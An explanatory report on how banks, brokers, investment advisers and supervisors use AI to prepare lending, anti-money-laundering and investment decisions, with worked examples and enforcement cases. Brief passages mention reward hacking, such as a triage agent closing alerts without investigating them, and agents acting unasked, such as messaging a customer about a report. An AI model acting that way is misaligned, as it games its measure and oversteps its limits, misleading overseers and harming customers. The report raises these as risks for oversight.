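# AI-supported decisions by banks, brokers, investment advisers and financial supervisors

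## What does it mean for AI to prepare a financial decision?

Banks, brokers, investment advisers and the public authorities that supervise them increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions. Software reads a loan file, scores the applicant, flags an odd payment, ranks firms by risk or drafts a letter, and a person then decides. Preparatory work is all the collecting, extracting, scoring, flagging, ranking, summarising and drafting done before the decision. Junior staff and simple computer filters have done such work for decades, but software can now cover more of it, from the first search for documents to a proposed conclusion in full sentences.

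### Who decides, and about what

Banks, brokers and investment advisers are financial intermediaries, firms that stand between savers and users of money. A bank decides whether to lend and on what terms, and whether to report a customer's payment to the authorities as suspicious. A broker buys and sells securities for customers and often recommends what to buy. An investment adviser gives advice for a fee and often trades on the client's behalf.

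Supervisors are public authorities that monitor financial firms or markets and can order changes or impose penalties. Their staff decide which firms to examine, which shortcomings a firm must fix, who gets or keeps a licence, and whom to sanction. The technology supervisors use in their own work is called suptech.

Two supervisors will come up often. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices securities markets and the firms that work in them. It describes its mission as protecting investors, maintaining fair, orderly and efficient markets, and helping businesses raise capital (SEC, 2024). Following an executive order, the SEC now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. The legal standards have not changed. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates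 for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. In *From data to decisions*, McCaul (2024) wrote as a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board that the ECB's job as a supervisor is to ensure that banks remain safe and sound, not to dictate their business models.

The SEC and the ECB also differ in how many firms they oversee. The SEC (2026) counts more than 34,000 registrants and has to choose which of them to examine. The ECB's *List of supervised banks* shows 110 banks under direct supervision, while national authorities handle the smaller ones day to day. ECB staff review the large banks' capital, liquidity, profitability, governance and risk management every year, and the 2025 round covered 105 banks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB SREP review findings and supervisory priorities for 2026–2028* (2025). So a ranking at the SEC can determine whether anyone examines a firm.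 ECB staff will review a large bank anyway, so the software there probably matters more for what it shows them.

### The chain from data to decision

Most of these decisions pass through roughly the same steps, although small firms merge several of them and not every case needs all nine.

| Step | Example | What software can settle before a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Pull an applicant's account history and tax returns | Which sources count |
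| Extract | Find the income figure in a long filing | Which facts leave the document |
| Score or flag | Estimate a borrower's risk of default; flag a cash deposit | Which files a person opens |
| Rank | Sort advisers by risk before choosing whom to examine | The order, and so which files staff never reach |
| Summarise | Condense a bank's board minutes to a page | Which facts stand on top |
| Draft | Write a first version of a refusal letter | The wording and the stated reasons |
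| Recommend | Propose "refuse" or "close the alert" | The conclusion a person has to argue against |
| Decide | A loan officer or committee signs | Formally nothing |
| Review | An auditor or complaints handler checks the case | Which closed cases anyone reopens |

Banks' handling of suspicious payments shows how the chain works in practice. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to report suspicious activity. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US banking agencies agree on common examination standards, describes the process in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of its manual for bank examiners. An alert first comes from an employee, a police inquiry or a monitoring system. Investigators then research the customer, write down their conclusions and may recommend for or against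 filing a report. Their findings typically go to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee. The FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment", which is a fair reason for wanting a person to make it.

But by then the earlier steps have already done a good deal of sorting. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter reacts only when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Banks must report cash above that amount anyway, so people who want to avoid notice commonly deposit slightly less. The filter misses them, and investigators never receive a file. A harmful case that the system fails to flag is a false negative, and a harmless case that it flags is a false positive. For false positives, FFIEC mentions an inheritance or the sale of a house, either of which can make an account look odd for a month. The legal deadline for filing a report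 starts once somebody has reviewed the transaction and found it suspicious, not when the system flags it.

A filter's precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Suppose that 50 of a bank's 100,000 monthly payments launder money. A filter that flags 200 payments and catches 20 of those 50 has a precision of 10% and a recall of 40%. If the bank loosens the filter so that it flags 1,000 payments and catches 40, recall doubles to 80%, but precision falls to 4% and investigators have 960 harmless payments to clear. Other filters face the same trade-off. FFIEC instructs examiners that banks should not tailor alert volumes solely to existing staffing. A person who reviews only flagged cases can correct false positives but will practically never find the harmful cases that the filter missed.

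Ranking has a similar effect wherever staff have more files than they have time to review. The SEC oversaw more than 15,400 investment advisers, according to its *FY 2025 Congressional Budget Justification*. In fiscal 2023 it examined 2,362 advisers, about 15% of those registered, the trade publication Private Funds CFO reported in *SEC: Private funds' assets exceed banks'*. Staff choose firms by risk, based on factors that include earlier examinations, tips and complaints, conflicts of interest and access to client assets, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's New Exam Handbook*. An examined firm may receive a letter asking for corrective action, but when a firm ranks too low to be examined, nobody learns whether it should have received one.

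Later in the process, the software shapes what a person sees in the files they open. One ECB tool reads the questionnaires that banks submit about candidates for their boards, translates them where necessary and highlights relevant passages. Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, a speech by an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, stresses that this tool does not decide and only "prepares the ground". That is accurate, but this preparation can still influence the decision, because a supervisor with forty questionnaires to get through will naturally start with the highlighted passages and may stop there. A draft goes further than highlighting because it supplies reasons as well as facts, and rejecting it means writing a new text instead of just signing.

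Reviewing a decision afterward depends on the records kept at earlier steps. FFIEC's manual advises banks to record why they decided not to file a suspicious activity report. In October 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, clarified that neither the law nor its regulations require such a record, as JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains. Omitting the record saves work on harmless alerts, but it may also make it harder for an auditor to tell whether investigators had good grounds for closing cases that software suggested they close.

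### Three kinds of system and how they go wrong

The statistical scoring model is the oldest of the systems now in use. It takes past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and finds the combination of features that best separates the good outcomes from the bad. It then gives each new case a risk score, a number for how likely a bad outcome is, and the bank picks a cut-off. Payment monitoring often also compares a customer's activity with their own past activity or with that of similar customers.

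Such a model goes wrong when the past is a bad guide. FFIEC's example is a check-cashing business, which would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. If one has always deposited large sums of cash instead, a system that compares the account only with its own history will not flag the deposits as unusual. Scoring models can also repeat past unfairness, because they learn partly from a lender's earlier refusals. They also produce a score for nearly any input, including cases they cannot handle well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on as usual unless its designers built in an explicit mechanism for passing the case to a person. An applicant with an unusual income history may get a poor score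 without any warning to the loan officer that the model's training data included few people like her.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from text and can read, summarise, translate and draft it. Financial institutions often connect them to internal documents. A user asks a question, a search tool retrieves the passages that seem closest to it, and the LLM writes an answer from those passages, ideally with links to them. McCaul describes a variant in which the model turns a plain-language question into code that looks up a figure in a database.

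Machado describes the typical failure as answers that can be "fluent, confident – and wrong". The ECB's remedy is to tie answers to authoritative sources and keep the evidence one click away. This helps with invented facts if people do click, but it helps less with omissions. If the search component never retrieved the page on which a bank admits to a loss, the summary will mislead the reader even if every sentence is correct and every link works. In the database variant, the code can also fetch an accurate number for a slightly different question, an error that is easy to miss.

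An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human direction. Given an alert, it might open the account records, search the news for the customer's name, compare the two, write a case note and propose closing the case. Agents usually have an LLM at their core and share its weaknesses, and working in steps adds to these because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the news search picks out the wrong John Miller, everything after it builds on that mistake. If each of ten steps goes right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten go right only about 60% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a good agent catches some of its own. An agent with permission to act can also do something nobody asked for, such as sending the customer a message, before the person who was supposed to decide has had the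 chance.

Often a scoring model raises the alert, an agent gathers the material and an LLM writes it up. Each stage may look fine to the people responsible for it. Model risk management is the set of procedures a firm uses to test, approve, monitor and retire the models it relies on. For example, a bank might retest its credit model every year and withdraw it when defaults no longer match the scores.

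### The person at the end of the chain

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system's contribution to a decision. The best known is the human in the loop, in which a person must approve or can change each output before it takes effect. For example, a compliance officer may have to release every draft report before the bank files it. An override is a human decision that departs from what the AI proposed, such as when the officer files a report although the software proposed closing the alert.

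Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to override it. It includes failing to notice what the machine left out. An investigator might close an alert because the score is low, without opening the account, or might read a summary without noticing that it omits lawsuits. The second error is harder to detect because the summary contains no visible mistake. Over a longer period, people can also lose the ability to do or judge a task that a machine has taken over, which is called deskilling. A credit analyst who has worked from AI summaries for five years may no longer spot a weak balance sheet unaided. Machado treats deskilling as a real risk among the ECB's own staff.

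Explainability, the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a given output, is meant to help them check that output. A loan officer who can see that two missed payments lowered the score can check whether the applicant really missed them. The EDPS cautions that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases, but may not expose its limits in the unusual cases where a human check is most needed.

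### When has a person actually decided?

A person may sign off on a decision that a system has, in effect, already made. The EDPS calls human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations "quasi-automation", a term borrowed from the researcher Ben Wagner. In its example, police officers in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that where people rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. It does not claim that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker, for which the law has its own tests.

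A bank's credit committee has always depended on what an analyst chose to put in the memo, and nobody concluded that the analyst made the decision. Relying on AI to prepare a file may not make the AI the decision-maker either. Machado argues that AI gives supervisors a more complete view than they could assemble by hand, and more time to challenge it. Both points seem right, but a committee can ask the analyst what she left out, and another analyst would have left out different things. When an institution uses one threshold or summarising tool for every file, the same omissions affect them all. That consistency is useful if the tool is good, but otherwise it makes the error systematic.

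Agreement with the software also proves nothing by itself. If a loan officer follows the recommendation 98 times out of 100, the model may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking it, and the override rate is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the officer could see the original documents, had the time and knowledge to disagree, and would have noticed a wrong recommendation.

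## How do banks use AI when they decide on loans and suspicious payments?

Almost every large bank in the euro area now uses AI for something, but only a minority seem to use it to score borrowers. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, which produces text or code. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave both figures in a speech in September 2026. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026) put the use of any kind of AI at more than 85% in February 2026. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common EU banking rules, reported 92% in September 2025 in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025). The EBA looks at a wider group of banks and may define AI differently, so the three figures do not form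 a trend.

These percentages include banks that use AI for any purpose, from helping programmers to refusing loans. The percentages for particular decisions are much lower. In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the ten using it for credit scoring were about 67% of the large banks with such systems in production, and the ten using it for fraud detection were about 26%. That implies roughly 15 large banks used AI for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection, or about one in seven and one in three of the 110 banks in the ECB's 2024 data. Both shares have probably risen since.

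Banks have mostly used generative AI for other work. Machado lists IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support and relationship management. None of the 13 banks used it to score borrowers or detect fraud. They cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness as reasons not to use it for credit scoring. But the EBA found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, and it names "detection and notification" of suspicious activity among the most common uses. The difference may only reflect the small sample of 13 banks. However, the EBA's category also combines detecting a suspicious payment with telling the customer about it, and a language model is much more obviously useful for writing the message.

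### What 13 banks told the ECB

The workshops lasted three to four hours each and took place between May and August 2025 with banks from nine countries. The banks described their own systems, and the ECB did not assess whether the descriptions were right. In *AI's impact on banking*, the supervisors' summary, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn against generalising from the workshops to the whole sector.

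Banks use fairly conventional models. For both credit and fraud, they mainly use methods built on decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than €30,000 or has missed a payment. Gradient boosting, a common version, adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks appear mainly in fraud detection. No bank lets a model keep learning after deployment. A frozen model is easier to audit, because the version that scored an applicant in March is still there in June, but it becomes less accurate when borrowers or fraudsters change their behaviour, until the bank retrains it.

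Banks told the ECB that a human in the loop remained central, but they meant different things by it. The ECB charts nine answers on credit scoring: four banks used AI to support the decision without making it, one had staff manually review the AI's decision, one had no human in the loop, and three answered "other". For fraud detection, five banks reported manual review and four reported that AI supported the decision. The ECB notes that in some cases, the human's role in credit was only to explain the decision to customers who asked. Someone in that role cannot approve or change the decision, so they are not really in the loop.

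People generally make the decisions on loans, with small retail loans the main exception. The ECB's slides describe decisions on these loans as "sometimes" automated in one place and "often" automated in another, so the actual share is unclear. Banks add more human checking for larger loans, riskier applicants and more complex products.

Neither ECB publication specifies who at a bank may override a score or how the bank records overrides. This is a serious gap, because an override log is the obvious way to find out whether officers' judgement improves decisions. A useful log would hold the score, the proposed decision, the officer's decision and reason, and the loan's outcome. Even then, the bank would eventually learn who was right only when an officer approved someone the model would have refused, because a refused applicant has no loan to track. Some banks do have staff report their judgements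 to the model's developers during testing, which the ECB lists as an emerging practice.

### A loan application, from data to decision

Suppose Anna asks her bank for €10,000 to buy a used car. The bank first collects her application form, her account history and usually a report from a credit bureau. Mistakes in this data carry through to every later step. If the records still show a loan that she paid off last year, the AI model will overstate her debts without any sign of an error. Only a few of the workshop banks reported that they apply their data standards effectively and have adapted them to AI models.

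The model then estimates Anna's probability of default, p. An estimate of 4% means that about four of every 100 applicants who resemble Anna in the data the model uses will fail to repay. The bank has to use this group estimate to make a decision about Anna herself.

The simplest rule for doing so compares what the bank earns if she repays with what it loses if she does not. Let m be the margin, the share of the loan that the bank keeps after its funding and running costs. Let L be the share it loses when a borrower defaults, after selling any collateral and collecting what it can. The expected profit on each euro lent is

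(1 − p) × m − p × L

The bank should lend if this is above zero, so if m − pm − pL > 0. Rearranging gives m > p(m + L), and therefore

approve if p < m / (m + L)

With a margin of 3% and a loss of 45%, the limit on the default probability is 0.03 / 0.48, or 6.25%. The bank earns €300 if Anna repays her loan and loses €4,500 if she defaults, so one default cancels the earnings from 15 good loans. It expects to make €108 if her estimated default probability is 4%, but to lose €180 if it is 10%.

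The limit depends heavily on the inputs. If the car is solid collateral and the loss on default falls to 20%, the bank can accept applicants with a default probability of up to about 13%. A higher interest rate also raises the limit in the formula, but it may push some borrowers into default and send the safest ones to a competitor. The formula ignores the capital that the bank must hold against the loan and any later business with Anna.

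The calculation also assumes that p is correct. If the model estimates Anna's probability at 5% when it is really 7.5%, the bank expects to gain €60 when it should expect to lose €60. Machado points out that bias in historical data is unfair to applicants and can also harm the bank's own soundness if it leads to systematic mispricing of risk.

### Which applicants does a person ever see?

A common design uses two limits, and few banks would use 6.25% as a single cut-off. The system approves every applicant below the lower limit, refuses every applicant above the upper one, and refers those in between to an officer. Where the bank sets these limits determines what the officer's judgement can achieve.

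Say that 1,000 people apply. The model puts 400 of them below 2%, 250 between 2% and 4%, 120 between 4% and 6.25%, 80 between 6.25% and 9%, 90 between 9% and 15%, and the last 60 above 15%. Here are three places a bank could put the band, with invented but not outlandish numbers:

| Referral band | Approved automatically | Seen by an officer | Refused automatically | What the officer can change |
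|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 9% | 650 | 200 | 150 | Refuse some whom the break-even rule accepts, and accept some whom it refuses |
| 2% to 6.25% | 400 | 370 | 230 | Only refuse people whom the rule accepts |
| 6.25% to 15% | 770 | 170 | 60 | Only accept people whom the rule refuses |

All three banks could truthfully claim that staff review borderline cases. The bank whose review band runs from 2% to 6.25% has the most human review, at 370 files. But if the model wrongly scores an applicant at 8%, her file does not reach the bank's officers, so they cannot correct the error, however good they are.

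The same arithmetic helps to explain why banks automate small loans. For an applicant exactly at the break-even point, an officer who could foresee every default would be worth 2.8% of the loan, since the bank would earn its margin on the 93.75% of such applicants who repay and avoid lending to the rest. That comes to €28 on a loan of €1,000 and about €5,600 on one of €200,000. Real officers can't predict defaults that well, so half an hour of their time will rarely earn back its cost on the small loan.

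Review is worth most near the break-even point, and its value falls more slowly above that point than below it. For an applicant with a 2% risk of default, knowing for certain whether they will repay is worth 0.9% of the loan. At a 15% risk, it is still worth about 2.6%, because most of these applicants would repay. A bank that wants to find good borrowers whom its model underrates therefore has a reason to extend the review band to higher-risk applicants. Experiments on loan officers' discretion can test how well they identify those borrowers.

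Another reason to review some refusals is that the bank never finds out when the model rejects a good borrower, whereas a default on an approved loan shows up in the data and the next version can learn from it. An error against a group of applicants can therefore persist for years while the model looks accurate on every loan the bank made. A bank could also refer applications to staff because the data are thin or contradictory, whatever the score. Automatic refusal has legal consequences too. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it.

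Some banks now want AI agents to handle the steps around the score. According to the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026), ING's chief operating officer expects agents to be able to reshape all product fulfilment, the work between a customer's request and the finished product. The bank reportedly has mortgage agents in early production in the Netherlands and Germany. This is a second-hand report of a company's plans, so it is weak evidence of what the agents do. But an agent that requests missing payslips and checks whether a file is complete can affect the outcome without changing the score. If it wrongly treats a file as incomplete, the application may stall.

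### When a language model drafts the credit memo

For a large business loan, unlike Anna's, an analyst writes a credit memo that sums up the borrower for the officer or committee who will decide. The memo typically covers what the company does, why it needs the money, its accounts, its other debts, the collateral, the main risks and a recommendation. The supporting file can run to hundreds of pages of accounts, contracts and property valuations.

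An LLM connected to the file can do much of this writing. It drafts each section of the bank's template from passages its search tool retrieves, and the analyst corrects the draft and adds their own view. This could save hours on each file and may let the analyst spend more time judging whether the business makes sense.

It is hard to tell from official figures how many banks use generative AI to draft credit memos. The EBA lists summarising documentation and drafting legal documents among the relevant uses of general-purpose AI and agents, and Machado mentions contract reviews, but neither treats credit memos separately. In the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026), banks report which AI techniques they use for 19 purposes, which include credit scoring and document processing but not credit memos. The ECB's 85% for generative AI covers all uses in a bank, so it cannot be taken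 as the share of banks that draft memos with it.

An omission in such a memo differs from a wrong score, even when both do the same damage to a particular loan. Suppose a wholesaler asks for €2 million. The draft memo describes a steady business, and the committee puts the risk of default at 3%. Page 212 of the file contains a guarantee that the wholesaler gave for the debts of a struggling sister company, but the search tool did not retrieve that page. Anyone who had read it would have put the risk at 9%. With the same margin and loss on default as before, the committee expects a profit of €31,200 when it should expect a loss of €26,400.

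A scoring model that wrongly produced 3% would have led to the same bad loan, but the bank has a decent chance of catching that error. If it made 1,000 loans with a score of 3%, about 30 should default, and if 60 do, the people responsible for model risk management will know that something is wrong. The missing guarantee won't show up in the default figures this way. The wholesaler's default will look like ordinary bad luck, since 3% of such borrowers default anyway, and the next memo will leave out something else. To find the error, somebody has to go back to the original file, but after a default the natural place to start is the memo.

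The two errors also look different to the person deciding. A loan officer knows that a score is a single number that leaves out most of what matters, but a well-organised memo with a heading for every risk appears complete. Banks also use these memos for larger loans, where they give people the most control over the decision. The committee can refuse the wholesaler's loan, but the memo gives it no reason to do so.

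Analysts also miss important details in long files, especially when they are tired, and an LLM that searches the whole file may well miss them less often. A bank would need to know how often the analyst and the LLM each leave out something that would have changed the decision, and whether they tend to miss the same things.

### A payment alert, from rule to report

Banks look for two kinds of bad payment and have very different amounts of time to catch each. One is payment fraud, in which someone tries to steal a customer's money and the bank tries to stop the payment before it leaves. Reported payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* (Montagner, 2026), a speech by another member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. More than half of fraudulent credit transfers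 involved manipulating the payer. In those cases the real customer logs in and sends the money, so a fraud model has to rely on context, such as a new payee or an amount that is unusual for that customer.

An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, so the software must release or hold it before a person can check it. The banks that spoke to the ECB all kept people involved in fraud detection, but for some this meant oversight afterwards, for example when a client complained. Few had explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure.

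Banks handle suspected money laundering more slowly than suspected fraud. The customer is a willing party, the payment has usually gone through, and the bank must decide whether to report it. No victim comes forward, so the bank seldom learns whether a suspicion was correct. This means that a laundering model often has to learn from investigators' past decisions rather than from confirmed crimes, as a fraud model can, and it will pick up what investigators tend to miss as well as their skill.

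The work starts with monitoring, where a fixed rule or a scoring model flags suspicious payments. Both suit this step better than agents because a bank has to screen enormous numbers of payments cheaply. An alert is more useful if it includes the reason for the flag, since the investigator otherwise has to guess what to look for.

The next step is triage, in which staff or software decide which alerts are urgent, which can wait and which can be closed without an investigation. AI is probably most influential and least visible at this step. Many alerts have an innocent explanation, for instance that a customer shares a name with a person under sanctions but was born 30 years later. An AI agent can look up the date of birth, record the mismatch and propose closing the alert, or close it itself if the bank allows this.

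Analysts investigating suspicious payments used to gather material by hand from sanctions lists, company registers and news archives. AI agents can now compile and reconcile these sources and document their findings, keeping a record for regulators, according to a Thomson Reuters analysis cited in PYMNTS's *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders' Risks From AI*. Thomson Reuters sells compliance software, so its analysis is better read as a description of what the products are meant to do than as a measurement of their performance. In *How AI helps us create long-term value*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO describes a more modest tool, GAIVA, which summarises conversations with clients for analysts who work on money laundering.

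If the activity still looks suspicious after review, the bank reports it to the authorities. An LLM can draft the narrative part of the report from the case notes. The US filing deadline runs from the review rather than from the alert, and software can make the review harder to date, for example when an agent marks a case "suspicious" in a note on Monday and no one reads it until Thursday. A more basic danger is that an agent that can email customers could tell one about a report, which is generally illegal.

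The EBA's 2026 questionnaire lets banks report using agentic AI, which it defines as systems that run on LLMs and act with a high level of autonomy, for identity checks, transaction monitoring and customer risk profiling. It has no separate line for triage, investigation or the drafting of reports, so it will not establish how far along this chain banks use agents.

### Do the time savings hold up?

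The usual claims for AI in this work are that it reduces false positives and saves analysts time. Banks in the ECB's workshops reported higher accuracy and fewer false positives in fraud detection, but they measured this themselves, and the ECB published no percentages. Singh and colleagues say banks have trouble putting a financial figure on the benefits, which matches repeated findings from on-site inspections. AI Pulse Daily Brief reports that a summarising tool at ABN AMRO cut the time client advisers spend wrapping up calls by up to 50%. That figure is a maximum rather than an average, and it doesn't cover money-laundering investigators.

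A percentage would not be enough on its own anyway. Take again the bank whose loosened filter flags 1,000 payments a month, of which 40 launder money, while another 10 slip through. An analyst needs 30 minutes for each alert. The bank could let a triage model close the 600 alerts that look safest, or it could have an agent prepare every case so that the analyst needs only 12 minutes:

| Arrangement | Alerts a person opens | Analyst hours | Laundering cases a person sees | Harmless alerts a person clears |
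|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI after the alert | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 960 |
| Model closes 600 alerts, 4 of them wrongly | 400 | 200 | 36 | 364 |
| Agent prepares all 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 960 |

Both uses of AI save 300 hours. The bank with the triage model can also truthfully report that it has cut false positives by 62%, and its precision rises from 4% to 9%. But its recall drops from 80% to 72%, because the closed alerts now include four launderers whom the filter had caught. The bank with the agent has no such cut in false positives to report, and in principle it still catches all 40 launderers. However, an analyst with 12 minutes for each alert and a tidy case note may clear some of them, particularly if the note leaves out an incriminating fact. A bank's figure for time saved is therefore hard to judge without knowing which way it used AI and how many harmful cases it still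 catches.

How a bank measures an AI system's performance also matters. Montagner warns banks about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its performance measure without doing the underlying task. His evidence comes from research by the AI company Anthropic, not from a bank, but the same problem could easily arise at one. For example, a triage agent rated by the number of alerts it closes could close them without properly investigating them.

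The bank could check the triage model by having investigators reopen some closed alerts at random. If they reopen 60 of the 600, there is only about a one-in-three chance that the sample includes any of the four launderers, so finding none in one month's sample would be very little evidence that the model works. The bank would have to keep sampling for months, or reopen far more files, before it could trust the model, and this would use up some of the hours it had saved.

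## How do brokers and investment advisers use AI before they recommend or trade?

When a broker or investment adviser makes a poor recommendation, the client bears the loss and the firm may still collect its fee. The firm therefore has less financial reason to look for errors in its software than a bank does, since a bank that lends on a wrong risk score loses mostly its own money. Securities law has to provide some of the missing incentive.

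The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists investment research, portfolio management, trading, client service and compliance among the common uses of AI. People keep quite different tasks depending on the use:

| Use | What the software produces | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automated advice to clients | A portfolio for each client and the trades that keep it on target | The questions, the menu of funds and the rule that links them, but seldom an individual portfolio |
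| Research and proposals for a human adviser | A summary, a shortlist or a draft proposal | Whether to recommend the investment to this client |
| Surveillance of staff | Flagged messages and trades | Whether to close, investigate or report each alert |
| Model-driven trading | Forecasts, position sizes or finished orders | The model's design, settings and limits, and when to switch it off |

### Advice with and without a human adviser

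Automated advice services, often called robo-advisers, usually start with a questionnaire about the client's goals, income and comfort with losses. The software turns the answers into a score, matches it to one of several ready-made portfolios and buys the funds. If rising share prices push the portfolio away from its target mix, the software sells some shares and buys bonds. Staff make the important choices about how the service works before any client signs up.

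Suppose a service asks four questions and scores each answer from one to five points. Ruth is 62 and needs her $300,000 in three years, which earns her one point. She gets five for staying calm about losses, four for a stable income and five for experience. Her total of 15 out of 20 puts her in a portfolio with 80% in shares. If shares then fall by 35% and her bonds hold their value, she loses $84,000 shortly before she needs the money. Capping shares at 40% for anyone who needs their money within five years would have halved the loss. The software worked as designed, but its designers let a high tolerance for risk make up for a short time horizon, so every client with similar answers gets the same unsuitable portfolio.

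A human adviser could catch this by talking to Ruth for ten minutes. But advisers increasingly work from material that software has prepared, such as summaries of fund prospectuses or draft proposals for client meetings. The adviser still decides whether to recommend the fund. Research comparing human and machine stock analysts suggests that each can pick up things the other misses, so an adviser using AI may well do better than one working alone.

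An adviser also has to show their reasoning. Under the SEC's 2026 examination priorities, examiners review whether advisers considered and documented the client's objectives, costs, unusual product features, liquidity, volatility, time horizon and the cost of getting out, according to Mondaq's *SEC Announces 2026 Exam Priorities*. An LLM can write a paragraph on each of these in seconds, which helps a careful adviser but makes the file weaker evidence of care, because the LLM can write the paragraph on liquidity whether or not the adviser thought about it. As with a bank's credit memo, the adviser may not notice an omission, such as a fund's rule that investors can withdraw only once a quarter, which would matter a lot to somebody like Ruth.

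### Watching staff and running trading models

Brokers also have to review their employees' messages and trades for signs of misconduct. Older surveillance systems search for listed phrases such as "guaranteed return" or "delete this". A language model can in principle flag a message such as "same favour as last time, before the announcement?", even though it contains no suspicious word. Software can then connect the message to a purchase made ten minutes later, and a compliance officer decides whether there is an innocent explanation.

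As with payment alerts at banks, the officer can't correct what the software doesn't flag. *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025), by the law firm Cahill, warns that a failed monitoring tool could mask violations in several areas at once. Surveillance also covers only the channels that the firm records. If an adviser pastes a client's details into a chatbot on a personal phone, the firm has nothing to review. This is one reason *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Debevoise, suggests giving staff approved AI tools and training.

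In model-driven trading, the software forecasts prices, decides how much to hold and often sends the orders itself. A portfolio manager at a fund that trades slowly may review a list of proposed trades each morning. Nobody can do that for a model that trades every few seconds, so people have to use their judgement before trading, when they test the model and set its limits, or afterwards, when they check its results. Guidance to brokers from 2015, which Cahill summarises, calls for testing trading algorithms before they go live and for keeping the development environment separate from the live one, so that a model under development cannot place a real order.

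### Whose recommendation is it?

US law treats the broker, not the software, as the party giving advice. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, requires a broker who recommends a security or investment strategy to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. The broker must disclose the important facts, take reasonable care, deal with conflicts of interest and maintain policies for complying with the rule. Reasonable care includes understanding the product and having reason to think it suits the particular customer. A broker who passes on a model's pick without understanding it would struggle to meet that standard, even if the pick turns out well.

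Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which combines a duty of care with a duty of loyalty. It applies throughout the relationship, whereas a broker's duty applies to each recommendation. An adviser who has agreed to manage a portfolio continuously must keep checking whether it still suits the client, even if an algorithm rebalances it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body under SEC oversight, also requires brokers to supervise their staff. Under Rule 3110, they must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law, and under Rule 3120, they must test it. FINRA has applied both rules to technology for years. Cahill cites its 2018 statement that outsourcing to a technology vendor "does not relieve" firms of ultimate responsibility, and its 2020 advice to keep an inventory of AI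 models with risk ratings and a back-up plan in case one fails.

These duties generally don't require a person to approve every recommendation. A robo-adviser can comply without this approval if its design is sound and somebody monitors the results. That seems sensible, since having an employee click "approve" on 5,000 portfolios a day would do little to help Ruth.

Regulators have also punished firms for faulty algorithms without relying on AI-specific rules. In August 2024, FINRA fined Brex Treasury $900,000 for failures that included an automated identity check that was not reasonably designed. The firm approved hundreds of poorly vetted accounts, whose holders then attempted more than $15 million in transactions with funds that failed to settle. At the end of that year, FINRA fined Interactive Brokers $475,000 after a faulty algorithm in a securities-lending programme left the firm $30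 million short of the amount it had to keep segregated. Cahill reports that nobody had directly monitored the algorithm's creation, launch and testing.

### Two Sigma: known weaknesses and an unapproved change

The largest of these cases concerns Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that relies heavily on quantitative models. The SEC (2025) announced a settlement with two of the firm's advisory companies on 16 January 2025. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023.

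In the meantime, a Two Sigma employee changed the settings of trading models without authorisation. The firm required approval for such changes, Cahill notes, but its controls did not stop the employee from bypassing the process.

A small change to a model's settings can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies its forecast for a share by a scaling factor to decide how much to buy. With a factor of 1 it buys $10 million, and with a factor of 2 it buys $20 million. If the share then drops by 10%, the clients lose $2 million instead of $1 million. Somebody watching the orders would see nothing odd, because the model is working as set. This example is invented and far simpler than Two Sigma's models, but it shows why the firm needed to control the settings as well as the orders.

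The SEC charged Two Sigma with breaching its fiduciary duty by failing to reasonably address known weaknesses in its models, and with related compliance and supervision failures. The firm voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The penalties also settled a separate charge under the whistleblower rules, so the $90 million was not for the model failures alone. Because the firm settled, no court ruled on the SEC's allegations.

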